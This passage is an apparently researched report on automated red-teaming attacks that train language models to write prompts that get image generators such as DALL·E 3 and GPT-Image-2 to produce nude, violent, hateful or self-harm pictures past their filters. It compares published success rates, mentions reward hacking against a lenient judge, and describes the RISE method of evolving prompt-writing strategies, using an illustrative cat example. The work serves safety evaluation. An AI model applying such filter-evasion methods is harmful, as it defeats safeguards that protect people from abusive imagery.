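The researchers looked more closely at three attacks that train a language model to write prompts. FGPI, from 2025, uses a vision-language model's comments on each attempt to guide a rewrite, and trains the language model on the results. RPG-RT, from *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling*, has a language model modify prompts repeatedly and trains it to prefer the versions that did better. Curiosity, originally designed to attack chatbots, rewards the language model for trying something new as well as for succeeding.

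The FGPI paper had reported an attack success rate of 85.71% on DALL·E 3, and the RPG-RT paper 31.33%. Kharlapenko and colleagues ran each program with its own kind of judge, then had Gemini score the same images. The images came from a local model for Curiosity and FGPI, and from DALL·E 3 for RPG-RT.

| Program | Success by its own judge | Success by calibrated Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | 100% | 0% |
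| FGPI | 55 of 75 prompts (73%) | 5 of 75 prompts (6.7%) |
| RPG-RT | 17 of 33 prompts (52%) | 3 pictures from 990 requests (0.3%) |

The bottom row exaggerates the effect of the judge, because its first figure counts prompts and its second counts pictures. Three pictures can come from at most three prompts, so RPG-RT's rate by prompt still fell sharply, from 52% to 9% or less.

NudeNet misses most violations, but it could still make RPG-RT look successful, partly because RPG-RT made 30 requests per prompt. In the DALL·E 3 set, NudeNet wrongly flagged about 2 of the 136 pictures that weren't explicit, or 1.5%. At that rate, 30 harmless pictures would include at least one "success" about 36% of the time, even without any training. Reward hacking could account for the rest of the 52%.

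When the researchers gave the three programs Gemini's scores to learn from, the share of successful pictures, again according to Gemini, rose from 0% to 13.0% for Curiosity, from 2.9% to 8.3% for FGPI, and from 0.3% to 1.7% for RPG-RT. So part of the problem was the scores the programs had learned from before.

### Changing only the threshold

Another experiment tested whether prompt writers trained against a lenient filter could beat a strict one. The researchers combined an open image model, FLUX.2 klein, with OpenAI's moderation tool, which scores pictures for sexual content. Both versions used the same image model, but the lenient one blocked pictures scoring above 0.85 and the strict one blocked those above 0.05. The figures are the shares of pictures that Gemini classified as successful.

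| Program and the judge it learned from | Trained and tested on lenient | Trained on lenient, tested on strict | Trained and tested on strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGPI, its own judge | 2.9% | 0% | 0% |
| FGPI, calibrated Gemini | 8.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Curiosity, calibrated Gemini | 13.0% | 0% | 0% |

An untrained writer managed 2.5% on the lenient version, so FGPI's training with its own judge had achieved almost nothing.

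A cat filter illustrates the second column. A writer trained against the lenient version can succeed with pictures that score 0.4 or 0.7 for cats, so training does not push it to find subtler ones. When the threshold drops to 0.05, the filter blocks all of those pictures.

The programs had almost no successes to learn from on the strict version. While collecting training examples for FGPI, the researchers got 51 successful pictures from 1,444 requests on the lenient version and 3 from 1,550 on the strict one.

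RPG-RT wasn't part of this experiment because it trains a new prompt-writing model for each system it attacks. Its weakness was its dependence on seed prompts. Kharlapenko and colleagues measured the similarity between prompts generated from the same seed, on a scale where identical meanings score 1. RPG-RT's prompts averaged 0.81, compared with 0.54 for RISE.

### Patched prompts, lenient judges or poor transfer

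A published attack can fail on a current product because the company has blocked its prompts, because the original judge overstated its success, or because the attack never worked on systems unlike the one it was developed on. These experiments are good at detecting the last two causes, but not the first.

The evidence on judges is the most direct. FGPI's rate fell from 73% to 6.7% on the same pictures, so neither a patch nor a change of target can explain the drop. The threshold experiment also isolates transfer, because it changed only the filter's strictness. But it tested just two programs on one open model, and commercial systems differ from that model in many other ways.

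Kharlapenko and colleagues don't measure how often companies patch out prompts that used to work. That would require running the same prompts on an older and a newer version of the same service, which nobody did. SneakyPrompt's rate of zero isn't evidence of patching either, because its developers had tested it on DALL·E 2 and never reported a rate for DALL·E 3.

PGJ and MACPrompt are more informative. Their developers reported double-digit success rates on DALL·E 3, although such figures sometimes count only prompts that pass the filter. The same judge gave 0% in the re-run, so a lenient judge can't explain the drop. The cause could be a change in DALL·E 3 or a difference in the reproduction, and it is impossible to tell which because the re-run used substitute language models and prompts.

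RPG-RT's fall from 31.33% to 0.3% probably has several causes. Its developers used ten hand-picked prompts that they didn't publish, and the re-run used 33 others. The original figure matches 94 successes in 300 attempts, which would fit ten prompts tried 30 times each. If so, both rates are percentages of pictures, but the tests still differ in the prompts, the judge and possibly the version of DALL·E 3.

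### Improving strategies instead of prompts

RISE edits strategies, which are sets of plain-language instructions for writing prompts, while most earlier programs edit one prompt at a time. A language model applies each strategy to several short scenarios. The program then keeps the strategies whose prompts score best and requests new variations on them.

If a service forbade cats, one strategy might be to describe places where cats usually live without naming any animal. This could produce prompts about a farmhouse kitchen, a fishing harbour and a second-hand bookshop. If only the harbour prompt works, the program still has evidence that the strategy is worth developing. A program that edited only the kitchen prompt would have missed that evidence.

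When success is rare, a strategy is also easier to assess than a single prompt. Suppose each picture has a 2% chance of success. A single prompt with three pictures will produce a success only 6% of the time, so the program will usually discard it. Twenty prompts from the same strategy, with three pictures each, will produce at least one success 70% of the time. RISE scores a strategy by its few best prompts, because an average over all its prompts would mostly reward avoiding blocks.

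The researchers tested this idea on the strict local setup, using the same search and the same 2,500 requests for both methods. According to Gemini, evolving single prompts succeeded on 0.9% of the requests, and evolving strategies succeeded on 3.67%. This comparison used only one run of each method, but three other RISE runs averaged 4.75% with little variation.

RISE starts with a human-written outline of a strategy and advice on what kinds of variation to explore, rather than with prompts that already work. It should therefore depend less on human seeds than RPG-RT does, but it still relies on more general human knowledge of how to get past a filter. When the researchers replaced the outline with a bare instruction and removed the advice, the success rate dropped from 3.67% to 0.3%.

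### How often RISE succeeded

RISE first sent 2,500 image requests to each product to search for strategies. It then kept the five best unchanged and sent another 1,500 requests using them. Every prompt got three images and counted as a success if at least one was explicit. The researchers didn't run the second stage on Leonardo.ai.

| Product | Search: Gemini | Search: people | Best strategies: Gemini | Best strategies: people |
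|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 11.84% | 5.16% | 24.44% | 13.33% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 10.28% | 5.72% | 15.80% | 9.47% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 2.32% | 1.52% | 5.06% | 3.27% |
| Leonardo.ai | 46.10% | 40.1% | – | – |

SneakyPrompt, PGJ and MACPrompt never succeeded against DALL·E 3, but after a new search it produced explicit pictures for more than one prompt in eight. A tester who used only the older attacks would have concluded that the model was nearly secure.

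The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the programs had different budgets and starting material. The best RPG-RT run, guided by Gemini, succeeded with only 1.7% of its pictures. RISE succeeded with 24.44% of its prompts, as judged by Gemini. Each prompt had three pictures, so at least 8.1% of the pictures requested were successes, roughly five times RPG-RT's best rate.

The human-verified rates for RISE may be somewhat low because people checked only the pictures that Gemini had flagged, and Gemini had missed 30% of the explicit pictures in the DALL·E 3 set.

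GPT-Image-2 was the hardest of the four to attack, at least at its default moderation setting, which developers can make more permissive. With three pictures per prompt, 1,500 requests cover at most 500 prompts, so a 3.27% success rate is at most about 16 working prompts. At that rate, an attacker who already had the strategies would need about 92 requests per success, compared with about 23 on DALL·E 3.

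OpenAI's results for ChatGPT Images 2.0, the product it released alongside GPT-Image-2, are close to RISE's. In OpenAI's September test, forbidden pictures would have got past the checks on 2.07% of sexual prompts. RISE succeeded on 3.27% of prompts, which corresponds to between 1.1% and 3.3% of pictures. The agreement may be a coincidence, since OpenAI used its own prompts and a broader category of sexual content. But the comparison doesn't suggest that OpenAI's fixed set badly understated the risk from this particular search. An attacker with a larger budget or better strategies could succeed more often.

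RISE also had difficulty with transfer. The researchers used results from the strict local setup to train a different language model to write prompts. Training raised the model's success rate on that setup from 3.91% to 6.82%, but on DALL·E 3 the trained version scored 5.35%, slightly below the untrained version's 6.19%. The strategies transferred better. A tester could use them to start a search on a new product, but would then no longer be searching each product equally.

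### Violence, hate and self-harm

The researchers also ran RISE on four other kinds of harm. Gemini flagged too many pictures for people to check them all, so people labeled a sample for each product and category. The researchers then multiplied the success rate based on Gemini's flags by the precision of those flags in the sample. For violence on Nano Banana 2, the rate was 54.9% and the precision was 0.38, which gives an adjusted rate of 20.9%.

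| Harm | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-injury | 0.9% | 47.0% | 11.2% |
| Graphic violence | 5.4% | 20.9% | 19.1% |
| Hate | 32.9% | 21.3% | 31.0% |
| Suicide | 10.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% |

The newer products did worse than DALL·E 3 on self-injury and graphic violence, even though GPT-Image-2 was much safer on nudity. A company can't assume that progress on one subject extends to the others.

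The language model that wrote RISE's other prompts produced too few violations of these two kinds on DALL·E 3, so the researchers switched to a different language model. A weaker attack on DALL·E 3 therefore doesn't explain the gap, which might have been wider with the original language model. Newer image generators may draw injuries more convincingly, or the companies may permit more of these pictures than the researchers' criteria do. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

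The adjustment probably makes some of the rates too low, because it treats each flagged prompt as if it had only one flagged picture. If Gemini flagged all three pictures from a prompt, and each had an independent 38% chance of being a real violation, there would be a 76% chance that at least one was real. The 0.9% rate for self-injury on DALL·E 3 doesn't have this problem, because people checked every success.

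People also disagreed about what counts as a violation. The researchers measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is how often two labellers agreed and $P_e$ is how often they would have agreed by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1. For nudity, kappa was between 0.46 and 0.57. For the other harms on DALL·E 3, it ranged from 0.24 for hate to 0.38 for self-injury. If chance agreement were 50%, a kappa of 0.24 would mean that two people agreed only 62% of the time.

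The labellers had almost no guidance for deciding, for example, whether a red liquid was blood or paint. Gemini had detailed criteria, so some of its apparent mistakes may come from the difference in instructions. For hate and suicide on the two newer products, only one person labelled 60 pictures per run, so agreement between labellers can't be measured. All the labellers belonged to the team that built RISE. Independent labellers might have judged some pictures differently, which could considerably change the rates for hate in particular.

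### What the companies have said

Kharlapenko and colleagues say they coordinate with the affected companies before publication, but they report no reply from OpenAI or Google. They plan to release their code and the criteria for nudity, violence and self-injury, but withhold the strategies, attack prompts and unsafe pictures. Other researchers could then repeat the search, but they could not check the pictures behind the published rates.

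Kern (2026) reported in October, in *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*, that researchers had got past both companies' blocks on nude pictures and that newer models were said to be even more vulnerable. If Kern means RISE, its published results for nudity do little to support the claim about newer models. During the search stage, people confirmed successes for slightly more prompts on Nano Banana 2 (5.72%) than on DALL·E 3 (5.16%), but with the best strategies, both newer products had lower success rates than DALL·E 3. Kern's claim could rest on later tests, since OpenAI released two version 2.5 models on 8 September and the RISE paper gives no results for either.
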